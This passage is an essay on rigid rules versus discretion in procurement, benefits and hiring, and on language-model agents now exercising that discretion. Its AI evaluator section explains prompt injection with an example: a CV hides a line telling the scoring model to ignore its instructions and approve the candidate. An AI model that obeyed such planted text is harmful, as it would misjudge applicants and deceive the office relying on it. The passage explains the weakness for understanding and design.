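# What bureaucratic rules protect against, and what is lost when AI agents are given discretion

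## Rules, discretion and AI agents in public offices and hiring

Public offices and large employers make many decisions by rigid rules. A road authority opens sealed bids and gives the work to the cheapest valid one. A benefits office reads the size of a payment off a table, and a civil service fills its posts from the top of a list of exam marks. Such rules can give silly results, and people complain with good reason. But they make it hard for an official to steer a contract to a friend, and let outsiders check afterwards whether anyone did.

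For a long time the main alternative to a rigid rule was a person's judgment. Language models can now assess a bid, a claim or a CV, and offices have started to use them. Robles (2026) reported in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* that the US Defense Department increasingly uses AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations, and that one company has gone to court over an Army award. No federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI for this purpose, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

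### Rules and standards

A rule, such as "the lowest valid bid wins", specifies in advance what outcome follows from easily checked facts. A standard, such as "best value", states a goal and leaves the decision-maker to judge how to apply it.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gave an economic account of the choice between them. The drafters of a rule settle its content before anyone acts, whereas an adjudicator settles the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore take more effort to create, since the drafters have to work out answers for cases they have not yet seen. Standards take more effort to use, because people have to guess how an official will read them and the official has to think each case through. A rule therefore tends to be more economical where an office makes the same decision many times, and a standard where cases are few and unlike one another.

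Rules also produce wrong results because drafters choose facts that are easy to check but only roughly match what they care about. An income ceiling turns away a family that has a sick child and earns one euro too much, and lets in a student whose parents quietly pay the rent. Lawyers call these two faults underinclusiveness and overinclusiveness. More detail, such as an extra line for families with a sick child, can reduce both. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from whether something is a rule, so even a very detailed rule is still a rule if the drafters settled its content beforehand.

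### Discretion and its abuses

Discretion is the freedom to choose between outcomes that the instructions all allow. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, take an early definition from Kenneth Culp Davis, who in 1969 described it as an official's freedom, within the limits of the office, to choose between "possible courses of action and inaction". A caseworker who may award anything from 200 to 400 euros has discretion, unlike a clerk who has to award the 312 euros listed in a table. Inaction counts because leaving a file at the bottom of the pile is also a choice.

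Favouritism is deciding in someone's favour because of who they are or what they gave, rather than on the stated criteria. An example is a buyer who scores a brother-in-law's bid higher for "quality" than it deserves. Capture is lasting control of an office's decisions by an interest that the office should treat impartially. For instance, established taxi firms might choose the members of the taxi licensing board, which then rejects newcomers year after year. Under a standard, either abuse can happen without anyone openly breaking an instruction, because a word like "quality" can hide many motives.

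Proving such a thing depends on auditability, which is an outsider's ability to tell from the records whether a decision followed its criteria. A losing bidder who can see every price and every ground for exclusion can check in a few minutes whether the lowest valid bid won. "Best value" is much harder to check, because the bidder would have to reconstruct how a panel weighed the criteria against each other. Goldsmith and Yang argue more generally that audits and performance reviews rely on predictable, standardised decisions, and that discretion makes decisions vary from case to case.

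A public office can award contracts, grant benefits and choose employees under rigid rules or under looser rules that leave room for judgment. Under rigid rules for awarding a contract, the office publishes a specification, takes sealed bids until a deadline, rejects those that don't meet the specification and signs with the lowest remaining bidder. Under looser rules, a panel reads the proposals, scores each firm's technical approach and record, and may pay more for a bid it thinks better.

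Dutch child benefit is decided almost entirely by rule. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the municipality registers a birth, the record passes to the Social Insurance Bank, and the amount changes when the child turns 6 or 12. A caseworker, by contrast, uses discretion when judging whether a household is in real hardship and what would relieve it. A public employer can hire strictly in order of exam marks, or a manager can read the CVs, interview five people and choose the one who seems most suitable. Many procedures combine the two by requiring a fixed minimum qualification before an interview.

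### From the front desk to the software

Discretion has not always been held by the same people. The classic account of discretion is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of these workers "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, police officers decide whom to arrest for an offence that a legislature has defined. Prison guards file injurious reports on inmates for "silent insolence", and decide for themselves what counts as a dirty look.

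Lipsky thought more rules would not have fixed this. Welfare regulations were already so long and changed so often that workers could follow only the most basic ones. Police officers could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw. Some situations are too complicated to script, and in others the public wants a response suited to the person, such as when a judge sentences an offender or a teacher instructs a child. Lipsky acknowledged that workers did not always use their discretion well. They had too many cases and too little time, and at worst they gave in to favouritism and stereotyping. He also observed that reformers cut workers' discretion at some times and widen it at others.

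Pokharel and Das (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides of official recommendations as a limited resource that front-line staff use up, and find that staff override most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. A person's chance of an exception may therefore depend partly on the calendar, though the Monday decisions aren't necessarily wrong.

By the time Lipsky wrote, computers were already taking over some of this work. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed the Dutch student grants office through the change. Its officials once decided for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how large it should be. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student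 arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

The office began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But a machine can take over a step only if the earlier steps produce results in a standard form, so each round of automation pushed the office to define more categories in advance. By the early 1980s an official did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. The Student Finance Act of 1986 specified the assessment in such detail that staff only typed in the forms. The software made and printed the decision, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

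The Netherlands also removed discretion from traffic fines in 1990. Before then, a prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate, and driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit brought a fixed fine whatever the circumstances.

According to Bovens and Zouridis, discretion moved from front-line staff to system designers and the lawyers who work with them. They have to define vague terms and turn statutes into decision trees, and each choice they make applies to everybody at once. The designers of the student finance software, for example, built in one reading of the travel expenses scheme that the administrative court did not accept. Zouridis and colleagues report that front-line staff also keep some discretion, because in complicated areas of law those who enter information into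 a system can still influence its output.

Zouridis and colleagues give figures for this older automation at two Dutch agencies: in 2014 software decided 77 per cent of child benefit applications, and it decides some 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. Civil servants took the rest, such as benefit cases with a fraud flag or an international element. Bovens and Zouridis note that a law in if/then form is easy to put into software, while a law that only lists interests for an official to weigh is not. People therefore continued to apply standards of this second kind.

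### Artificial discretion

That limit has now largely gone. Young, Bullock and Lecy named the new situation in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), before the current language models existed. They define artificial discretion as the use of artificial intelligence to augment or automate the exercise of administrative discretion. They say it might reduce problems such as officials granting lucrative contracts to political allies, and argue that AI could be less corruptible because it ties decisions more closely to the input data. They also warn of less transparency and more inequality. They recommend full automation mainly for tasks that need little discretion, and AI as an aid to people where tasks are less structured.

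Kozachek and Srivastava's *Read and Ignore* (2026) points out that earlier systems took discretion away from the front line, whereas agents built on language models exercise it themselves. An agent told to "have a look at the proposals" faces the same open cases as Lipsky's caseworker, without the caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge. The study put ten models into simulated public-service workplaces with open-ended instructions. The share of runs in which a model produced a document or set itself a task ranged from zero for one model to 90 per cent for another, and the choice of model made more difference than the wording of the instruction. Most of the ten date from 2025 or earlier and several are small, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best systems do now. The spread still matters because an office that buys a model is also choosing, perhaps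 without noticing, how its agents will use their discretion.

Kaplow's comparison of the costs of rules and standards also changes. If a model can assess ten thousand applications against a standard for little money, the cost of applying standards is no longer much of a reason to prefer rules for mass decisions. The case for rigid rules then has to rest more heavily on their other benefits, above all protection against favouritism and capture.

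### How an AI evaluator works

An AI agent is a language model that reads files, uses tools and makes or recommends decisions with little step-by-step direction. An AI evaluator is an AI agent that scores, ranks or selects bids, claims or applicants.

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) used a simple system to assess 2,267 British research proposals, and their setup shows the basic steps. An operator first writes the instructions, which the researchers based on the criteria that funders publish for applicants and reviewers. The system then takes in the submitted documents. In this study most were PDFs, which a program converted into plain text. The software combines the instructions and the proposal in a prompt, the text that a model receives, and the model returns an assessment with a score. A careful operator also logs all inputs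 and outputs so that somebody can review the case later.

The same proposal can get a different score on a second run, because a model produces its answer partly by chance. Thelwall and colleagues therefore submitted each proposal up to ten times per model, with small changes of wording, and averaged the results. Four scores of 4 and one of 5 average 4.2, so the proposal may be slightly better than one that scores 4 every time.

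On a scale where 1 means two rankings are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated, the best model reached 0.19 against individual reviewers, who reached only 0.24 against one another. These were small and medium-sized models that could run inside the funder's sealed computer system, and they saw only two sections of each application, so stronger models with the full file would probably do better. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that models ranked proposals almost as well from the title and abstract alone, so a respectable score does not prove that a model weighed the evidence. The paper concludes that the scores are guesses from patterns and hardly evaluations at all.

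Operators can choose how a model assesses applications and what happens to its output. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) describes a system for choosing which experiments get time on shared scientific instruments. The system compares every pair of proposals, and the model has to summarise both, compare them and give its reasoning before it names a winner. A hundred proposals make 4,950 pairs, which is more than a committee would compare. The funder La Caixa uses language models to pick out applications that are unlikely to succeed, and people check those rejections. Another office might decide on the score alone.

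In all these designs, the instructions and the evidence both reach the model as text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a properly built database, which keeps commands apart from data so that nothing a user types into a form can run as a command. A language model doesn't separate the two. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text in a submitted document to influence the AI that reads it.

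The Dutch child benefit system uses a fixed formula to calculate payments from a date of birth and a few other facts, so the same facts always give the same payment. A parent can lie about a fact but can't influence how the formula treats it, and a lawyer who wants to know why a claim failed can look for the line of the program responsible. An AI evaluator, by contrast, takes in whole documents, any sentence of which may change the score, and its operator has not settled the hard cases beforehand. This allows it to apply a standard, but also makes its decisions harder for an outsider to check.

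### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what offices should do. Some would keep rigid rules, because they leave an official or a machine little discretion that could be bought. Others would let AI agents use judgment, so that people whose cases the drafters didn't foresee get decisions that fit them. Others would leave judgment to people who can be held accountable for it, and use AI at most as an adviser. Some would accept bounded discretion, which lets the decider use judgment only within limits that the decider cannot change.

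## The case for keeping rules: how they block capture and favouritism

People who would keep rigid rules point to what offices were like without them. They don't usually claim that rules give the right answer in every case.

For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won the American presidency gave government jobs to its friends and supporters. Americans called this the spoils system, and according to the National Archives' *Pendleton Act (1883)*, it was in full force by the time Andrew Jackson was elected in 1828. Appointees had to contribute time and money to their party's political work. As the government grew, there were more jobs to hand out. The Partnership for Public Service's *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service* puts the federal workforce at under 5,000 in 1816, over 50,000 in 1871 and over 100,000 a decade later. In 1881 a disgruntled job seeker fatally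 shot President James Garfield, and in January 1883 Congress passed the Pendleton Act.

The Act required open, competitive examinations for the posts it covered and told offices to choose "from among those graded highest", which left appointing officers only a little choice near the top of the list. An examiner who corruptly gave a false mark could go to prison for up to a year. Nobody involved in an examination or appointment could consider a recommendation from a member of Congress, except about the applicant's character or residence. If two members of a family already held covered posts, a third could not get one. Offices had to report appointments and removals in writing to a new Civil Service Commission, which kept the records.

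Before 1883, a senator who wanted a clerkship for his nephew might have needed only a letter to the right official. After the Pendleton Act passed that year, the nephew had to score well on an examination for any post it covered, or somebody had to falsify his mark, which left the examination paper as evidence. At first the Act covered only a tenth of the government's 132,000 jobs, so senators could still use their influence to fill many of the others. It now covers most of the government's 2.9 million jobs.

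The German sociologist Max Weber described this sort of office as a general type in the early twentieth century. In his essay, reproduced in Oregon State University's *Bureaucracy*, an official's authority to give commands is "strictly delimited by rules", and the office employs only people with the qualifications the rules require. Weber worried about what such offices would do to individual freedom, but their officials act "without regard for persons", treating everyone as a case, so a minister's cousin gets the same treatment as anyone else.

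Government contracts have a similar history. *Competitive procurement with corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004) collects some of the worse examples. Operation Ill Wind, a US investigation of defence contracts in 1988, led to the conviction of 46 people and six companies, with $190 million in fines and penalties. In Italy, a judge from the "clean hands" corruption investigations reported that a kilometre of subway cost $227 million in 1991 and $97 million after the authorities acted. These are anecdotes, and other things may have changed in Italy at the same time. But even without an exact figure for the cost of corruption, they show why a government would want sealed bids, a public opening and an award to the lowest valid bid.

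### What an official has to sell

In *International Cooperation Against Corruption*, the economist Robert Klitgaard (1998) gives the formula C = M + D – A, meaning that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Corruption tends to appear where someone controls a good that people can't get elsewhere, decides who receives it and how much, and doesn't have to answer for the decision. In *Remarks By Robert Klitgaard at the Carter Center Conference*, he concludes that clear rules are less open to corruption than systems "where official discretion is paramount".

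The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* objects to the formula. It works better as a checklist than as arithmetic, since nobody has units for monopoly or discretion. A city has one road authority and a country has one child benefit office, so reformers can do little about monopoly but a good deal about discretion.

Klitgaard also calls corruption a crime of calculation, not passion. Many officials will take a bribe when it is large, the chance of being caught is small and the penalty is light. Police and auditors raise the chance of being caught, and courts set the penalty. A rigid rule reduces the size of the bribe, because it limits what the official can offer in return. If a table fixes a payment at 312 euros, a claimant gets 312 euros whether or not they bribe the clerk. The clerk can still take a bribe to speed up a claim or overlook a false document,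 but not to increase the payment.

Under a common way of scoring bids, an office awards up to w points for price and up to q points for quality, with w + q = 100. The lowest price, L, earns all w points, and a higher price p earns w × L/p. Suppose a bribed official rigs the quality scores as far as possible, giving the favoured bidder all q points and a rival who bid L none.

The rival scores w. The favoured bidder scores w × L/p + q, and therefore wins as long as

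w × L/p + q > w, which means p < L × w/(w – q).

With 70 points for price and 30 for quality, the favoured bidder can charge up to 70/40 of the lowest price, or 75 per cent more than the rival, and still win. With 95 points for price and 5 for quality, the limit is 95/90, or about 5.6 per cent more. The table shows how quickly the limit rises as quality gets more points, for a contract on which the rival has bid one million euros.

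| Points for price | Points for quality | Price below which the favoured bidder wins |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | €1.06 million |
| 90 | 10 | €1.13 million |
| 80 | 20 | €1.33 million |
| 70 | 30 | €1.75 million |
| 60 | 40 | €3 million |
| 50 | 50 | no limit |

If the job would also cost the favoured firm one million euros, the most it can gain by winning is €750,000 under the 70/30 split and about €56,000 under the 95/5 split. It won't pay a bribe larger than its gain, so the 95/5 rule cuts the largest bribe it would pay to about a thirteenth of what it would be under the 70/30 split, without anyone having to look for bribes. Under the 95/5 split, a firm whose costs are 10 per cent above the lowest bid can't make money from the contract, however much the official favours it.

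Real officials are more careful than this one, because a competent firm given zero for quality would complain. If the official risks a gap of only d quality points, the limit becomes w/(w – d). Under the 70/30 split, a gap of 10 points, a third of those available for quality, allows a price about 17 per cent higher. Under 95/5, a gap of a third of the quality points allows a price less than 2 per cent higher.

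The cap has two weaknesses. It depends on at least one honest rival, because bidders who fix prices together raise L, and therefore the limit. It also applies only to price, so a favoured firm can still bid low, collect undeserved quality marks and deliver poor work.

Offices choose very different weights. *Auction Design and Favoritism* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) looks at how American electric utilities bought power from outside producers. Virginia Power put 70 per cent of the weight on economic factors, while Boston Edison put 25 per cent on price and some more on nearly monetary factors. Under the formula above, 25 points for price and 75 for quality would leave no limit at all.

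Burguet and Che worked out what a buyer should do about this. In their model, two firms each offer a quality, a price and a secret bribe. The official who assesses quality can overstate the quality of whichever firm bribes more, up to a fixed amount they call the official's manipulation power. The amount is limited because some lies are too obvious. An official buying a high-speed railway can't rate a conventional train above the newest French or German model, but can argue that one of those two suits the country better.

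The buyer should count quality at its true worth if the official is honest, but at less than that if the official is corrupt. The lower weight reduces the effect of exaggerated quality scores on the result and makes the firms compete harder on price. With quality at full weight, the more efficient firm always wins if the official's manipulation power is no more than a third of that firm's advantage. It wins only two times in three if the manipulation power equals the advantage, and its chance of winning approaches one half when the manipulation power is very great.

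Burguet and Che also find that slight corruption can help the buyer, since the better firm cuts its price so that a bribe can't beat it. Under the buyer's best scoring rule, the winner supplies lower quality than would be ideal. Defenders of rules accept that loss in exchange for protection against corruption.

### Inspectors and the people they inspect

A government can't check every bid or building site itself, so it sends inspectors, who may collude with the people they inspect. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed this problem using an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor counts the faulty parts in a sample and reports to the owner, who sees only that the parts have arrived.

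If side deals are impossible, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then has no reason to lie and reports the true number of faults, and the owner pays the worker accordingly. But suppose the worker can do the supervisor favours that the owner can't see. The worker loses money for every fault reported, so both can gain from a low count. The owner might tie the supervisor's pay to the number of faults reported, but then the pair will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split it. In this extreme case the reports are worthless, and the owner wouldn't hire a supervisor. The supervisor becomes somewhat useful again if the owner can observe something else about the quality of the work.

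The favours needn't be money. Tirole mentions defence contractors who give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. The government can see the new job but can't prove it was a favour, because the contractor can say it hired the civil servant for his talent. A foreman who covers for his workers gets less trouble from them in return. Such arrangements depend on trust, so they become easier the longer people work together, which is one reason to rotate staff or bring in outside auditors.

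Another remedy is to give the supervisor less to decide. The main feature of rules, in Tirole's view, is that they "leave no discretionary power to their enforcer". His example is a foreman who may not let a worker take a day off, even when the foreman, unlike management, knows the worker has a good reason. Management can check whether the worker was there more easily than whether the excuse was good. Tirole also describes the employee who agrees that a rule shouldn't apply to you but applies it anyway. He acknowledges that his evidence that organisations behave this way is casual. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011), however, argues that giving more discretion to the middle layers of an organisation can prevent collusion between managers and line workers.

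Laffont and Tirole applied the argument to public contracts. A government wants to buy from one of two firms, and relies on an agency that may know which offers better quality. The government's best policy depends on whether it can verify what the agency reports. If the information is soft, meaning that the government has only the agency's word, an agency that doesn't itself care about quality will say whatever its side deals reward. The government learns nothing from its report, and does best to ignore quality and treat the two firms alike. When the government can pay only a fixed price, this means taking the lowest bid, as in the French procedure called *adjudication*.

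Other information, such as a test result, is hard, which means the government can check it. The agency can hide it but can't make it up. Suppose the agency could collude with a domestic firm but not with a foreign one. The government can then announce that the foreign firm wins when costs are equal and the agency offers no evidence about quality. Hiding a good test result for the foreign firm no longer helps the domestic firm, so the agency has no reason to hide it. In the model, this simple rule removes the whole loss from the threat of collusion. If the agency could collude with either firm, the government has to pay the agency to produce evidence of large quality differences, and should give small differences less weight than it would if the agency were honest.

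So the theory doesn't support a lowest-price rule everywhere. Laffont and Tirole say that even soft information can be useful if the agency cares about the quality of what it buys, as a hospital might when buying scanners. They also describe US Air Force procedures in which officials may choose a more expensive bid but must justify it with ratings. A quality score that nobody outside the office can verify is soft information, whether it comes from a panel or an AI model.

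### Lobbying an honest decider

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining, influence costs, and organization*, argue that all this still matters when the person in charge is intelligent and incorruptible, because the people affected will spend time, effort and ingenuity trying to sway the decision. They call the resulting losses influence costs. Candidates for promotion polish their credentials when they should be working, and staff waste hours finding out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them.

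Decisions also get worse, because decision-makers depend on information from people with a stake in the outcome. The US Congress, for example, has to rely on the military to learn what the military needs. It knows that ambition and rivalry between the services bias what it hears, but it can't tell how much. George Shultz, a former Secretary of State, complained that "nothing ever gets settled in this town" because people in Washington never give up arguing.

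Milgrom and Roberts argue that even an honest decider can't just ignore lobbying, because the decider won't want to when the time comes. Suppose a manager promises to promote whoever produces most this year, so that everyone concentrates on the work. At the end of the year, the best producer turns out to be less suited to the new post than a colleague with better training. Promoting the colleague is now the sensible choice, and a manager who is free to do so will. The staff expect this, so they spend the year collecting certificates. The manager would have done better to give up the choice in advance.

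Rules can discourage lobbying by basing decisions on facts that lobbying can't change, such as a date of birth. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of Japanese firms that promote largely by seniority. Such rules help most where a decision matters a lot to the people competing but little to the organisation, such as a choice between two almost equally good candidates. But they also put some less qualified people in important jobs and leave useful information unused, which Milgrom and Roberts count among influence costs.

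This is the argument for rules that applies most directly to AI agents. Influence costs arise wherever a decision is still open and what people say can change it, whatever the decider's character. People who support AI judgment often start from the fact that a model has no relatives to favour and no use for money, but that doesn't remove these costs. If a model reads each applicant's case and decides on the merits, applicants have a reason to spend money on whatever presentation makes a favourable decision more likely. Those who can afford the most help gain an advantage that they wouldn't have if the office looked up a number in a table.

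### A record that an outsider can check

Rules also help losing bidders. The International Anti-Corruption Resource Center's *Potential Scheme* lists common ways project officials tamper with bids. They open the bids in private or don't read out the prices. They "lose" part of a bid, extend the deadline so that a friend can change an offer, alter the criteria halfway through, or score bids arbitrarily.

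If the rule is that bids are opened in public at noon on Friday and the lowest valid bid wins, most ways of favouring a bidder plainly break it, and a losing bidder can prove this from the times and prices alone. Arbitrary scores are harder to challenge, because the loser would have to prove that the panel didn't believe its own marks.

Losing bidders' ability to check an award matters because the government often can't check it itself. Laffont and Tirole point out that the body with the real interest in a fair award seldom has the resources to run every auction, and relies on firms to report abuses. Some firms stay quiet because they fear the awarding office will hold a complaint against them next time. When Laffont and Tirole wrote, the European Commission was considering anonymous complaints, though they wondered how anyone would establish the facts anonymously. A clear rule makes that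 easier, since the complaint can consist of two published prices and anyone can make it.

The same clarity protects honest officials. If a minister calls a procurement officer about a particular firm, the officer can reply that the firm wasn't the cheapest and that everyone will see the prices. Under a "best value" standard, the officer would have to defend a personal opinion against the minister's.

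A rule that awards the contract to the lowest valid bid is still weak if officials have discretion over what counts as valid. An official may still be able to reject the cheapest bid over a missing signature, or cancel the whole tender over a supposed mistake in the specification and start again. The rule protects only as well as its test of validity, so that test has to rest on facts as simple as the price.

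### Captured and dodged rules

The main objection is that somebody has to write the rules, and an interested party that can't influence the decision may influence the drafting. The easiest way is to tailor the specification to favour one bidder. Burguet and Che mention officials who steered contracts by adding a few lines that required a type of equipment only one company made. The office then takes the lowest valid bid, as the rule requires, but only one bid is valid, and an auditor who compares the record with the rule will find nothing wrong.

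*Rigging the Scores* (Chen, 2024) suggests that favouritism can be routine in China's open public auctions. Procurement officers can agree on a winner with a group of firms and write the scoring rule to suit that firm. The other firms in the group submit bids that are meant to lose, so that the auction reaches the minimum number of bidders. Using statistical tools built to detect this pattern, Chen estimates a corruption rate of about 65 per cent. The estimate is inferred from bids and scoring rules rather than convictions, but procurement experts usually agreed that the rules flagged by the tools were suspicious. According to the World Bank's version of the paper (Chen, 2025), the corrupt auctions favoured local, state-owned and less productive firms.

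Tailoring can also serve a whole cartel. Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok (2006), in *Public Markets Tailored for the Cartel*, modelled two firms that repeatedly bid against each other before an official who can shape the selection criteria. In their 2008 version, the firms take turns winning, and the official adjusts the criteria each time to fit the firm whose turn it is. The firms don't need to work out which of them is cheaper for a given job.

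Favouritism can also occur after a contract is awarded. Ganuza (2021), in *Renegotiation and Discrimination in Symmetric Procurement Auctions*, shows how a sponsor can help a favourite supplier even when the law requires equal treatment of all bidders. The sponsor leaves the project design vague, and the parties renegotiate the contract later.

Officials can also arrange a purchase so that a rule doesn't apply to it. Most procurement systems require a full tender only above a certain value, because a tender for a box of pencils would cost more than the pencils. Suppose the threshold is €100,000 and a road repair will cost €180,000. An official who wants to give the work to a friend can order the northern half in March and the southern half in May, at €90,000 each, and neither order needs a tender. Procurement codes commonly forbid such splitting, and an auditor can look for it by adding up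 everything an office bought from one supplier in a year. The official may avoid that check by using two suppliers with the same owner.

Defenders of rules have a fairly good reply to the problem of tailoring. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that rules too "must be decided upon" and that people will lobby over them. They answer that people may put little effort into lobbying if the drafters settle a rule long before anyone applies it, when nobody can predict who will gain. They add that the rule must then be hard to change. An exam syllabus or a benefits table roughly fits this description, because it applies to thousands of people whom the drafters have never met. A specification for one bridge doesn't, because an official writes it for a single purchase and usually knows who is likely to bid. The scoring rules in Chen's auctions don't fit it either. On this view, capture happens where officials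 still have discretion, and the remedy is to take away more of it, for example with standard specifications that an office can't alter for each job.

A tailored specification is also easier to catch than a biased score, because it is published before the award and excluded firms can read it. Chen estimates from a simulation that having evaluators review calls for tender anonymously would remove suspicious rules and attract more bidders, improving social welfare by 10 per cent. Chen is less optimistic about China's national anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2012, because general investigations may not be enough against such deeply ingrained practices.

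Predictable rules can also help cartels, and more drafting won't fix this. If the lowest price always wins and the office publishes every price, cartel members can see at once who has broken their agreement. *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* examines whether subjective scoring by Japan's infrastructure ministry makes collusion harder by leaving bidders less sure why someone won. A government may therefore have to choose between guarding against favouritism by its officials and guarding against collusion by its suppliers. Klitgaard also warns that an anti-corruption drive can create so much red tape that it does more harm than the corruption it prevents.

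Whether rules do more good than harm may depend on who would decide without them. For *Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (2020), Bosio, Djankov and colleagues asked over 1,200 lawyers, builders and officials in 187 countries how their government would buy the same imaginary job, resurfacing 20 kilometres of road for $2.5 million. Countries with stricter procurement laws had less perceived corruption, especially after adjustment for national income. Overall, though, stricter laws were not associated with better roadworks, meaning fewer delays, cost overruns and quality problems. They were associated with better roadworks in countries with low levels of education, which the researchers use as a sign of weak public administration (a correlation of 0.30), and with worse roadworks in countries with high levels (–0.32).

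These are correlations between survey answers, so they can't show that the laws caused the difference. Studies of individual officials who gain or lose discretion are a better test. But Bosio and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the pattern. An official with discretion can exclude a bad bidder, or a good one in return for a bribe. A rule that forces the official to accept the lowest bid prevents both. The public gains from the rule where officials would mostly have taken bribes, but where they would mostly have used their discretion well, the rule stops them from turning away a firm that has cut its price by cutting its quality.

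## The case against rigid rules: judgment by AI agents or by accountable people

Under a lowest-bid rule, an office may have to hire a firm that it knows does bad work. Steven Kelman (1990) made this complaint in *Procurement and Public Management*, a study of how US federal agencies bought computers. Officials knew which suppliers had let them down, but the rules meant to keep officials honest made it hard to use that knowledge. A supplier could promise a lot, deliver late, and still compete for the next contract on equal terms, whereas a private company would have stopped buying from it. Kelman wanted officials to have more freedom and to answer for results, and he got the chance to push for this as head of federal procurement policy under President Clinton.

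In *The Procedure Fetish*, Nicholas Bagley (2019) criticizes American government procedure more broadly, including environmental reviews, public consultations and court challenges as well as fussy rules on hiring and procurement. Lawyers often defend such procedures as a protection against regulatory capture, but Bagley argues that they can make capture worse, because a rich industry can pay people to contest every step and most of the public can't. This objection has less force against a sealed-bid auction, which has few steps to contest, than against a two-year consultation. Still, it is a reason to doubt that stricter rules for officials always protect the public better.

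Kelman and Bagley would both trust officials with more discretion. Some people who share their dislike of rigid rules would now give that discretion to AI agents. Others would give it only to a person who gives reasons for a decision and is accountable for it.

### Rules as a second-best answer

Supporters of AI judgment see rigid rules as second-best, the economists' term for an arrangement that makes sense only because of a problem nobody can remove. Offices adopted the rules because officials could take bribes and nobody could watch every decision. An AI agent has no relatives to favor and no bank account to receive bribes, and its operator can test it on thousands of old cases before it decides a new one. If that solves the problem, the reason for the rules is gone. Albania's promise of corruption-free tenders rests on roughly this reasoning.

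Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims from a table, and the table gives the wrong answer in 100 of them because its drafters left out something that mattered. A caseworker with discretion would correct 80 of those but wrongly decide another 120 as favours or for money. That makes 140 errors instead of 100, so the office keeps the table. An agent that corrected the same 80 claims and did no favours and took no bribes would leave 20 of the original errors. It may also make mistakes of its own, but it would still beat the table if it made fewer than 80.

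The models economists use to defend rules support the same conclusion. In Burguet and Che's model, the buyer gives quality less weight only to guard against a corrupt official, so an evaluator nobody could bribe would let the buyer pay for the better train. Milgrom and Roberts's argument about lobbying is harder to answer, because they already assumed an honest decision-maker.

Legal Theory Blog's *Yung on the End of Law* (2026) summarises a paper that gives a historical version of the argument. In it, the law professor Corey Rayburn Yung describes law as moving from the will of a sovereign to general principles, and then to the huge legal systems of industrial countries. Yung argues that the wish to limit the damage fallible people do when they apply the law helped drive each stage. On this view, handing decisions to machines continues an old project. Yung adds that people raised much the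 same objections at every earlier stage.

### Asking the decider again

The claim that an office can test a machine in ways it can't test a person comes mostly from research on discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from how hard it is to prove why an employer turned somebody down. The manager may lie, or may not know the reason, since psychologists have found that people often make up reasons for their choices afterwards and believe them. Recruiters also have little to remember about each CV, because they spend only about six seconds on it, according to one eye-tracking study.

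An investigator can rerun an algorithm with one feature of the applicant changed and see whether the answer changes (a replay test). This can't be done with a manager who has interviewed a woman, because the manager can't forget that interview and repeat it with a man. An investigator could test an algorithm for favouritism in the same way, by changing the name of the firm on a bid.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, the program that scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that builds the screener from past data. They don't claim that algorithms are fair by nature. People decide which past employees and which facts about them go into the data, and what the trainer should try to predict. A police force that asks for officers who will make many arrests gets a different ranking from one that asks for officers who get on with the neighbourhood. If a force asks for the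 kind of people its managers used to hire, the ranking reproduces the managers' prejudices. But once people have made these choices, the algorithm has "no ulterior motives or hidden agenda", and the choices all leave records.

The possible gains are large. Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier work on New York judges' decisions about which defendants to jail before trial. It found that an algorithm that ranked defendants' risk more accurately could in principle have let the city jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

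They attach the condition that the law must force organisations to store the data and programs and hand them over for examination. Without such safeguards, they think discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They also had in mind a particular kind of algorithm, which an employer trains on its own records to predict an outcome it has written down.

With a language model bought from a supplier, an office can still experiment on the output, but it can't inspect most of the human choices behind it. The office can rerun a bid with the name changed, provided it has kept the same version of the model. It can't inspect the trainer, because the supplier has that, and the supplier didn't train the model to predict which contractor builds good roads. The office's only statement of what it wants is a paragraph of instructions.

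### Noise

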